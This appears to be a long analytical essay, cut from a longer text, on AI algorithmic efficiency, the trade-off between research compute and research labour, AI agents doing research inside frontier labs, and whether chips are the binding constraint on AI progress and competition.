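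Replacing the 2019 dataset with the 2025 one improved efficiency 12-fold, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one improved it 3.7-fold. The older dataset contained pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newer one came from a scrape of the whole web, filtered by a model that predicts which text will be useful. Changing both the dataset and the recipe improved efficiency by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is less than the 44-fold improvement expected from multiplying the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall.

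Large developers may benefit less from selective data. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, but a frontier model needs so much text that strict filtering could leave it with too little. Patel and Han also point out that better model recipes made very large training runs stable enough to finish, a benefit their test can't measure.

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, likewise credits most of the gain to data, but sees signs that new designs and optimisers have begun to contribute more than they did from 2022 to 2024.

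Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can make progress look faster than it is. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities for about 3% of its training compute. But the usual compute figures exclude the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation therefore helps followers more than a leader, which has no stronger model to copy.

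### The annual rate

Estimates of current progress differ partly because they treat data, distillation and reasoning training differently. (Reasoning training is reinforcement learning that teaches a model to work through a problem before answering.) Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools three estimates for training with one for inference. Ho's 2026 guess is meant to cover everything:

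| Source | Gain per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.6-fold | Public data and model recipes at 10^19 FLOP; no reasoning training |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | Model designs and training methods, 2012–2023; no reasoning training or better data |
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold (1.5 to 7.5) | Pool of training and inference estimates |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | About 3-fold | Pre-training only, with better data included |
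| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold (1 to 50) | Benchmark scores; some reasoning training, no distilled models |
| Ho (2026) | 10-fold (2 to 50) | All training, including reasoning and better data |

Other summaries differ just as much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2- to 6-fold, based on a 2024 study, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3- to 60-fold.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* shows why the ranges are so wide. It measures how test scores rise with compute among models that share a training recipe, then uses that relationship to calculate how much compute better methods have saved. Only three families of models, all from Meta, had enough data. Two imply that better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 4 to 5 a year. The third implies a factor of 20, and nobody knows why it is so different.

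The largest gap in the evidence is about reasoning training. No one can calculate an annual rate of improvement for it, because developers publish too little about how much compute it uses. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models helped about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. But reasoning models also cost far more to run, because they write much more before they answer. Forethought expects reasoning training to work better at larger scale, but finds no conclusive measurements. Its reasoning is that a model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes.

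Ho's figure of 10-fold a year is hard to explain with algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, although their designs are fairly similar. Ho thinks better data and gains that grow with scale explain much of the difference. A direct comparison suggests a slower pace of 2- to 5-fold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with about the same training compute.

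A frontier developer probably gets several times more from its training compute each year, if better data and reasoning training count. New model designs at a fixed scale seem to contribute much less. Patel and Han estimate this gain at only 1.24-fold a year, though in small models.

### Efficiency in inference

Better methods can also reduce the compute needed to run a finished model. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) compares better algorithms to a larger stock of hardware, and for inference this is almost literally true:

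tasks completed = number of chips × useful speed per chip × time ÷ compute per task

If a developer cuts the compute per task to a third, it can serve three times as many customers with the same chips, or the same customers with a third as many chips. For example, a developer that uses a third of its chips for customers and the rest for research could serve the same customers with a ninth of its chips. Moving the freed chips to research would increase its research compute by a third.

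Tadepalli's main estimate is a gain of about 3.2-fold a year. It comes from a separate study by Gundlach and colleagues, who tracked how quickly the price fell for reaching a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions. They used only models that anyone can download and host, because competition between hosts limits how much changing profit margins can distort the price. They then divided out the falling cost of hardware. Tadepalli cautions that the result rests on few models over a short period.

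Some of the most valuable methods hardly appear in training estimates. To produce each new token of an answer, a model reads stored information about every earlier token from memory. Multi-query attention replaces the many separate sets of this information in a standard transformer with one shared set, so the model has much less to read. Sanderson and colleagues report that in its original test, the method left training speed almost unchanged but cut the time to generate a token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds.

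FlashAttention does the same calculation as ordinary attention but moves less data between a chip's fast and slow memory. Its compute-equivalent gain is about 1 because it does the same useful arithmetic. But it cut the time to train Sanderson's larger model from 484 to 320 minutes, the same speedup as having 50% more chips. It does this by raising utilisation, so adding the speedup to a compute-equivalent gain counts it twice if the utilisation figure already includes it.

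Developers can also use more compute in training to reduce the compute needed for inference. By the Chinchilla formula, a model half the ideal size can reach the same loss if it trains on about 2.4 times as much text. Training then takes about 21% more compute, but every token the model later reads or writes takes half as much. For the 5.8-billion-parameter model above, the smaller version uses less compute overall after roughly half a trillion tokens of inference. Patel and Han say that developers train frontier models on up to 100 times as much data as the formula recommends for models of that size.

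More efficient inference may not leave chips free for long. Lower token prices attract more customers, and developers can use the spare capacity for longer reasoning or more reinforcement learning attempts.

### What this means for competition

A developer with half as many chips as another needs methods twice as efficient to have the same effective compute, and it would have to keep those methods secret. If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, its methods would have to be about eight months ahead (log 2 ÷ log 3 = 0.63 years). At 10-fold a year, a lead of less than four months would be enough, while at Patel and Han's 1.57-fold it would need about a year and a half.

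This calculation assumes that a method helps both developers equally. Methods whose gains grow with scale help the larger one more, even when both know them. A developer with ten times the compute of another could expect a reducible loss 14% lower if both used LSTMs, and 19% lower if both used transformers. With LSTMs, a 19% difference would require 24 times the compute.

The effect is much weaker between developers of similar size. OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, and the same exponents would widen that gap to about 1.8 times. For a university or start-up with a hundredth of a leader's compute, the gap would grow from 100-fold to about 600-fold. Such a developer might also never discover the method, because it may look useless at the scale they can test.

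## Whether finding better algorithms itself requires chips

Better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips, but researchers also need chips to find better algorithms. If they could reliably test algorithms on small models, a good team with a modest cluster could keep up with rivals that have far more chips. If reliable tests had to be close to the size of a frontier run, the developer with the most chips would tend to have the best algorithms too.

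### Why researchers have to test ideas

No theory predicts how much a change to a model's design or training will help, so researchers measure it. They train one small model with the old method and another with the new one, using the same compute, and compare the losses. If the new method does better, they repeat the comparison at several larger sizes and extrapolate the trend to the planned final run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an account of the company's own research, lists other steps: writing tests to judge the model, building the software to try the change at scale, catching bugs, and adding the successful ideas to a main training run.

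The larger each test is, the fewer ideas a developer can test with the same compute. The compute for one final training run is enough for 1,000 tests at a thousandth of its size, but only ten at a tenth. But a method can look better or worse in a small test than it would in a larger model, as experiments by Sanderson and colleagues showed.

Some ideas must be tested on many chips at once, even though the tests take little total computation. ZeRO, for example, splits the data that training keeps in memory among many chips. Showing that it worked took hardware about as fast as 50 H100s, but didn't require training a whole model.

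### What known innovations cost to develop

The ZeRO figure comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which lists 36 pre-training innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model. For each one, Barnett added up the arithmetic operations in the original paper's experiments and noted the speed of the hardware used.

Many of the innovations took very little compute to develop. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly a millionth of what Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model. At the speed Meta got from its chips, a single H100 could do that much computation in 28 hours. A quarter of the 36 innovations took a negligible amount, mostly because they do the same calculation more efficiently and don't need a full training run to check. Barnett finds that a team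 with only eight H100s could have developed about half of the innovations, as could a team limited to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

The requirements are rising, though. Among innovations that took a significant amount of computation, the amount grew 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.1-fold. If this continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP, or roughly a month on about 1,000 H100s. That many chips is still a tiny part of a frontier developer's stock, but more than most universities have.

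Barnett counts only the experiments in the paper that introduced each idea, so the figures leave out failed ideas, earlier work and most of the later tests that showed an idea still worked in large models. Those later tests matter a great deal for the transformer, because most of its advantage appears only at large scale. The list also excludes any ideas that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have kept secret.

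Developers' budgets suggest that the missing part is large. The transformer experiments would take 28 hours on an H100, which would cost $56 at $2 per chip per hour. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on R&D compute outside its final training runs, enough to repeat those experiments 80 million times. It used some of that money to generate data and to train models it never released. But a company would be unlikely to spend so much if it could learn what it needed from experiments on eight chips.

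### A production function for research

Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used one in which research compute (K) and research labour (L) produce research effort:

research effort = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

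The number γ sets the weight of compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, so more of one can make up for less of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits output. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

Research effort then determines how fast algorithms improve:

improvement per year = θ × A^φ × (research effort)^λ

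Here A is the current quality of the algorithms and θ is a scaling constant. The exponent φ determines whether progress makes further ideas easier or harder to find. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work.

Suppose compute and labour have equal weight and both start at 1, which makes research effort 1 as well. The developer then doubles its research labour without adding chips. With easy substitution, say σ = 2.58, ρ is 0.612 and research effort becomes:

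[0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2^0.612]^(1/0.612) ≈ 1.47

With almost no substitution, say σ = 0.1, ρ is −9 and research effort becomes:

[0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2^(−9)]^(−1/9) ≈ 1.08

In the second case the labour term nearly vanishes, and even unlimited labour would raise research effort by only 8%. Larger increases in labour widen the gap:

| Research labour, with compute fixed | Effort if σ = 2.58 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 0.1 |
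|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 1.47 | 1.41 | 1.08 |
| 10 times as much | 4.6 | 3.2 | 1.08 |
| 100 times as much | 35 | 10 | 1.08 |

A developer that uses AI as researchers might quickly multiply its research staff by 100, which is rarely possible by hiring people. This is why economists care so much about σ.

### Two opposite estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the way developers responded to prices. In the formula, a company that keeps its costs as low as possible raises its compute per employee by σ percent whenever wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. They therefore fitted this equation:

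ln(K ÷ L) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

Their data has 27 observations, each covering one year between 2014 and 2024 at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Staff numbers come from the data company PitchBook, training compute from Epoch AI, and compute prices from GPU rental rates. DeepMind and OpenAI published their staff costs for some years. For the rest, Whitfill and Wu estimated wages from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites.

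The baseline estimate of σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so compute and labour look like strong substitutes. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over the decade, and developers responded by using far more of it per employee.

Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. As frontier models grow, useful experiments may have to grow with them, so an amount of compute that paid for many informative tests in 2016 may pay for hardly any in 2024. In this version, the input is the number of near-frontier experiments that a developer can afford:

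E = x × (research compute ÷ training compute)

The factor x is how far researchers can shrink an experiment from frontier size and still trust the result. If a test at a thousandth of frontier size is good enough, x is 1,000. When experiments replace compute in the formula, the estimate of σ falls to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The formula doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

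An invented example shows how the same facts can support both answers. Over some years, a developer's research compute and its training runs both grow 1,000-fold, its staff grows 2.5-fold, and compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. Compute per employee has risen 400-fold in response to a tenfold change in relative price:

σ = log 400 ÷ log 10 ≈ 2.6

Now count experiments. The developer can afford as many frontier-size experiments as before, so it has 2.5 times fewer per employee. Each experiment takes 1,000 times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs 100 times as much relative to wages. That enormous price increase has barely changed the mix:

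σ = log 2.5 ÷ log 100 ≈ 0.2

It is hard to tell from the data which version is right, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio taken from a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimates of σ would stay the same. If it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong, because a fixed ratio means the number of experiments never changes.

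There are problems on both sides. If the baseline were correct, adding the size of training runs to the equation shouldn't have changed the estimate, but it did. The baseline also falls to 1.49 when the data starts in 2020, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating compute prices. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, which would make compute and labour mild complements.

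Barnett's low-compute innovations suggest that x is often large, at least for finding an idea in the first place. OpenAI's spending suggests that confirming ideas at scale takes far more compute. The truth is probably between the two estimates, which would mean that researchers can save a good deal of compute by choosing and designing experiments well, but can't do without it.

### Researchers that run on chips

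AI agents increasingly do research work, and they need chips to run. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday its human staff worked. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the humans'. These figures measure running time, and an hour of an agent's work may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's.

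Success rates say more about what the agents can do. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's estimates for tasks that agents finished without human help:

| Research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI estimates it at 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

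In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Favaro and Wright (2026) estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. According to Tadepalli, they divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and the company hasn't published them for individual categories, so outsiders can't check which parts of research Claude leads.

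All this uses a rapidly growing amount of compute. In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), puts the median at $2,400. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users reach $23,000 a day. Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that usage has recently doubled about every month.

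If usage kept growing at that pace, it would soon compete with OpenAI's other uses for its chips. If 1,000 researchers each used $2,400 worth of AI a day, they would use $876 million worth in a year, less than 2% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. After six more monthly doublings, the annual figure would be $56 billion. These figures are based on customer prices, which include a profit margin, so OpenAI's own costs are lower, but the difference would delay the conflict by only a few months.

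A developer therefore has to divide its research chips between running agents and running experiments. If agents and experiments are strong complements, agents that propose more ideas than the remaining chips can test are of little use. But agents can also save compute by choosing better experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025.

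If AI could do all of the research labour, compute would supply both inputs. Doubling a developer's chips would then double both its experiments and its AI researchers, and the formula above would give twice the research effort whatever the value of σ. Hiring better people would give a developer with fewer chips less of an advantage than it can today. Such a developer could still compete if its AI researchers were better or needed less compute to run.

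But adding more agents doesn't yet produce proportionally more ideas. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. When humans do this work, each 1% gain in speed costs about $2,500 in labour. Agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, including the cost of the experiments.

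### Signs that researchers have more ideas than chips

OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as AI removes other bottlenecks. The number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in August 2026, but the researchers also had far more compute than in 2025, so AI agents may not have caused the increase.

A security scare at OpenAI produced stronger evidence. On 7 August, the company restricted work on Astra, its most advanced model at the time, to more secure computing environments. Over the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers quickly used the freed chips for other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. If OpenAI had been short of ideas, more of those chips would probably have stood idle, though the replacement experiments may have been less valuable than the original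 ones.

Anthropic also sees a limit to what faster researchers can achieve. In a survey, its staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The company calculated that doubling its overall rate of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, disputes this. It guesses that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough, and interprets the AI Futures Project's model as implying about eight times.

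The production function lets us compare these claims. With equal weights and fixed compute, five times the labour doubles research effort if σ is about 0.74, while 40 times the labour doubles it if σ is about 0.51. The comparison is rough because overall progress also depends on training compute. On this reading, both sides think labour and compute are complements, but neither thinks σ is close to zero.

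Some evidence suggests that AI labour is already speeding up progress. METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary of the results, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. METR was quite uncertain about the estimate and said a true speedup of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise it. The result counts against the extreme case in which extra labour achieves nothing, although Anthropic's chips for experiments and agents were also multiplying.

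### How newer models treat the bottleneck

Whitfill and Wu asked whether AI researchers could keep accelerating AI progress with a fixed stock of chips. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate without limit only if φ were above 1, meaning that each discovery made the next so much easier that even a constant number of human researchers would be enough. They consider this implausible.

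Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call those estimates of σ inconclusive. They argue that nobody knows the right production function for AI research and that it would be better to measure directly how much research improves when AI does. In their model, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers are separate inputs, and either can become a bottleneck. But AI progress can also accelerate for a while before that happens, and revenue from better models can pay for more chips.

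They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it needs no additional people or chips. With their rough figures, this requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research effort by at least 15%. For comparison, they take the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported and spread it over the 16 points gained since early 2025:

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

That is 9% per point, well below the threshold, and they think the fourfold figure is too high. But the gain per point seems to be rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

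Tadepalli comes closer to predicting one, but leaves experimental compute out of the model. The only chips in it are those that run AI researchers, and the bottleneck is the work that AI can't yet do. In the main calibration, σ is 0.61, but here it measures how easily one research task can replace another. If AI can do half of all research tasks, unlimited AI labour raises research output at most 5.9-fold, because people still have to do the other half:

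(1 − 0.5)^(−1/(1 − 0.61)) ≈ 5.9

A self-sustaining acceleration requires AI to take over new tasks fast enough and each chip to do more and more research work. Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, since the simulations only cover a range of published estimates. The second condition is harder to meet. At the central estimate, each doubling of research input produces 1.07 doublings in the work a chip can do, and progress slows if this return falls below 1. A shortage of chips for experiments would therefore prevent the acceleration if it reduced the return by just 7% or so.

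Cunningham and colleagues also consider that even after researchers have found a better algorithm, a developer with a fixed stock of chips can't benefit fully if the algorithm helps only in large models. But they suggest that researchers may have found so many methods that favour large models because their employers kept buying more chips, and that the search could take another direction if compute stopped growing. Barnett likewise expects researchers who are short of compute to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for methods that suit the chips they have.

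## The case that hardware is the binding constraint, and the replies

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and AI agents that do research need chips to run. Many people in the industry conclude that hardware is the binding constraint on AI progress, meaning that a small increase in chips would speed up progress more than a small increase in anything else. This is harder to prove than the weaker claim that chips matter.

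### What would show that chips bind

Chips and researchers come in different units, so a fair test compares one more dollar spent on each. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

In this model, 1% more labour raises progress by about 0.55%, and 1% more compute raises it by about 0.45%. Suppose a developer spends five times as much on research compute as on researchers. Adding 1% to its compute then costs five times as much as adding 1% to its labour, so an extra dollar spent on researchers raises progress about six times as much as an extra dollar spent on compute. If the developer could hire as many equally good researchers as it liked, it should move money from chips to researchers until it spent slightly more on researchers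 than on chips. If it keeps buying chips instead, either the model gives compute too little weight or good researchers are the scarcer input.

High spending on chips is weak evidence that chips are the binding constraint. A sensible buyer who can get any amount at the going price keeps buying until another dollar spent on chips brings the same return as a dollar spent on anything else. In that case, only money is scarce. Chips are the binding constraint when buyers want more at the going price and can't get them, so they wait or pay well above the usual rate. Developers did both in the first half of 2026, although chip rental prices have eased since.

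METR's study of Anthropic comes closest to directly testing whether hardware is the binding constraint. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's research from accelerating further over the next year. That counts against the idea that a shortage of chips already holds the company back. But the size of the speedup is uncertain, with METR's estimates ranging from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how it analyses the benchmarks. Including other companies' models gives 1.4-fold.

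Tadepalli objects to METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup, because the estimate leaves out compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more R&D compute to test their extra ideas, increasing it at the same rate as their productivity. Tadepalli counts this extra compute and puts AI's share below 50%. A rough calculation gives a consistent result. If labour and compute rise together, labour accounts for 55% of the gain in the model above, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

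### A limit on the field or on one developer

A single developer can usually get more chips by paying more, as Anthropic did when it rented Colossus 1. The leading developers together can also get some more, because they probably use less than half of the world's AI compute and can outbid other users for the rest. Beyond that, the field as a whole can't get more, at least until the industry builds more factories and data centres.

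In February 2026, PC Gamer's *'The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated' says Google AI Studio lead* quoted Logan Kilpatrick, who leads the product team for Google AI Studio, calling compute the "rate limit" on AI's impact on the economy and society. Kilpatrick guessed that the gap between supply and demand was growing by a single-digit percentage every day. Even 1% a day would multiply the gap 38-fold in a year, so the guess is better read as an impression than as a measurement. Kilpatrick's remarks also concern how much people can use AI, and a shortage of chips for customers doesn't have to slow research. Anthropic kept most of its compute for R&D while it limited its subscribers' usage.

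A developer can also run short of chips when the field as a whole has enough. Axios points out that developers often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have. If they buy too much, their profits suffer, and if they buy too little, customers leave. One company may lack chips because it underestimated demand, while a rival has some to spare. Such a shortage can change who leads without slowing overall progress.

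### Ideas spread and chips don't

If ideas spread quickly, a developer's advantage in algorithms soon disappears, because its competitors can use the same algorithms. They can't use the same chips at the same time, so an advantage in chips lasts as long as the developer's contracts for them.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better methods and cheaper hardware. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that any given budget buys better performance, so the largest spenders also advance. If everyone has the same methods, the largest spenders reach each new ability first and the others follow.

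How long followers must wait to match the leader's existing models depends on how fast efficiency improves. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute needs methods ten times as efficient, which takes about two years if efficiency improves 3-fold a year. But *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, including gains from post-training. At that pace, the wait is seven to ten months. Some of this decline probably comes from distillation, which helps only followers. The estimate supports the view that methods spread fast, but it also means that even ten times as many chips may give a developer a lead of less than a year.

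The best reply is that leading developers now publish very little. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and training methods in 2019, but revealed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues say new methods now spread mainly through employees changing companies, leaks and independent discovery. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying it wanted to take out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

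A developer that finds a valuable new method every few months can stay ahead by keeping its methods secret, even if each one leaks within a year. But secrecy may benefit the developers with the most chips more than others, because they can also afford large research teams and often discover methods first.

Engineering skill is harder to copy than a method. xAI reportedly reached a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of only 11%, although rivals had shown that 40% was possible. A company can know that something is possible, and even roughly how to do it, without having engineers who can do it.

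### Better algorithms and the demand for chips

In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a strong model that had apparently been cheap to train, and Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. Many investors seem to have concluded that developers would need fewer chips. Amodei argued the opposite in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which is still one of the clearest statements of the hardware case.

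Amodei's argument starts from the scaling law and from compute-equivalent gains, which Amodei calls "compute multipliers". Amodei says every frontier company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold, and very occasionally 10-fold. A 2-fold multiplier would let a company build a planned $10 million model for $5 million. But a smarter model is so valuable that the company will still spend the whole $10 million and will probably try to raise more.

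Amodei expected both American and Chinese developers to soon use DeepSeek's methods in training runs costing billions of dollars. The main difference between them would then be how many chips they had. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips and most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought only well-enforced export controls could stop China from getting that many. Amodei runs a company that competes with DeepSeek, and he had called for stricter controls a few weeks earlier.

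Epoch AI made a similar argument in economic terms. When AI becomes cheaper, total spending on it may rise or fall, depending on how much more people buy. If the price halves and customers buy three times as much, spending rises by half. If they buy only 1.5 times as much, it falls by a quarter. Elsewhere, using water more efficiently has often increased total consumption, while more efficient cars mostly saved drivers money. In AI, spending on compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved rapidly.

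This holds only while more compute keeps producing something people want, and Epoch AI itself describes how that can end. The cost of computing fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, then shrank as a share of the economy even though computers kept getting cheaper. Once people own a good phone, they have little use for a second one. If AI never got much beyond chatbots, better algorithms would eventually reduce the demand for chips. But if AI can replace workers, companies could shift much of their wage spending to compute, and wages make up about 60% of American GDP.

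Demand for compute shows no sign of saturation so far. Epoch AI finds that the price of AI is falling 13-fold a year. Yet Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. This shows that chips are valuable, but whether they are the binding constraint also depends on how fast suppliers can make more.

Amodei also argues in his essay that chips limit developers least just after a new kind of training appears, because they have spent so little on it that small increases bring large gains. Early in reasoning training, spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought a huge improvement. Several companies could therefore build similar reasoning models if they started from a strong pre-trained model. Amodei expected this period to end quickly as everyone spent more.

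### "Meek" models and diminishing returns

Even if developers keep buying chips, their advantage over poorer rivals may shrink. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a rich developer with a "meek" one that never spends more than $1,000 on training a model. They use this scaling law, in which C is effective compute in FLOP:

loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)

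No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7. Both developers start with $1,000, which buys about 10^20 FLOP. Every year, hardware gives them 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms make that compute 2.8 times as effective. The rich developer also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 a year. Putting these numbers into the formula gives:

| Years | Rich developer's budget | Loss above 1.7, meek model | Loss above 1.7, rich developer's model | Gap |
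|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The gap is largest after 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the rich developer's budget keeps growing much faster. The rich developer has less and less loss left to remove, while the meek developer still benefits from cheaper chips and better methods. With the smaller exponent from Kaplan and colleagues' early scaling law, the gap peaks after about ten years instead.

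A small gap in loss may still be a large gap in ability. After ten years, the meek model's loss exceeds 1.7 by seven times as much as the rich developer's does, and that ratio keeps rising. Gundlach and colleagues also give a formula for how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts it better. The formula gives about 13 tokens at the peak and 30 after ten years, so the models would still be easy to tell apart.

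They therefore translate loss into scores on the knowledge test MMLU, and again the gap opens and then closes. But every test has a maximum score, so scores have to converge eventually. When a task requires several correct answers in a row, the rich developer stays ahead for longer. Pilz and colleagues similarly argue that the value of a better system depends on the task. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so improving them further is worth little, while being slightly better than the opponent in financial trading or a lawsuit can be worth a great deal.

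The model also assumes that better algorithms help both developers equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Gundlach helped write a few months later, casts doubt on this. The 20-fold gain it found for developers that stayed at 10^16 FLOP is only 1.3-fold a year. If the meek developer gained 1.3-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold, the gap would peak at 0.42 and still be 0.32 after ten years. This calculation probably overstates the difference, because $1,000 buys far more than 10^16 FLOP, but it shows how much the prediction depends on both developers gaining equally.

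Gundlach and colleagues admit they are unsure about training that goes beyond imitating human text. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data can teach a model new skills, so it may improve past the limit for models that only imitate. Small differences in loss might also decide which model wins when models compete directly.

Gundlach and colleagues' evidence from real models is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test, models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to use have been catching up with the best. But such models may have been expensive to train. When the researchers instead compared models by size, a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed steady or growing.

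The model is more useful for comparing a frontier developer with a small company than for comparing frontier developers with one another. If one frontier developer has 1.5 times as much compute as another, the formula predicts only a 6% difference in the part of the loss above 1.7. A modest advantage in algorithms could easily offset that.

### What slower compute growth would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reach a conclusion more favourable to the hardware case. They measure ability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that a model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, while OpenAI's R&D compute grew at nearly the same rate.

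Their model links the two with a pair of equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

improvement in A per year ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute, E is compute for experiments and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. F turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation has the same form as the one Whitfill and Wu used, with E in place of research effort. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at a steady rate proportional to it. More chips therefore both enlarge the training run and improve the algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues infer that F is a power law, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

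They checked part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use the same methods but different amounts of compute. A power law explained 91% of the remaining variation in time horizons, or 95% after they corrected for differences in data per parameter. Ten times the training compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The curve flattened slightly at the top, and they don't consider the evidence decisive.

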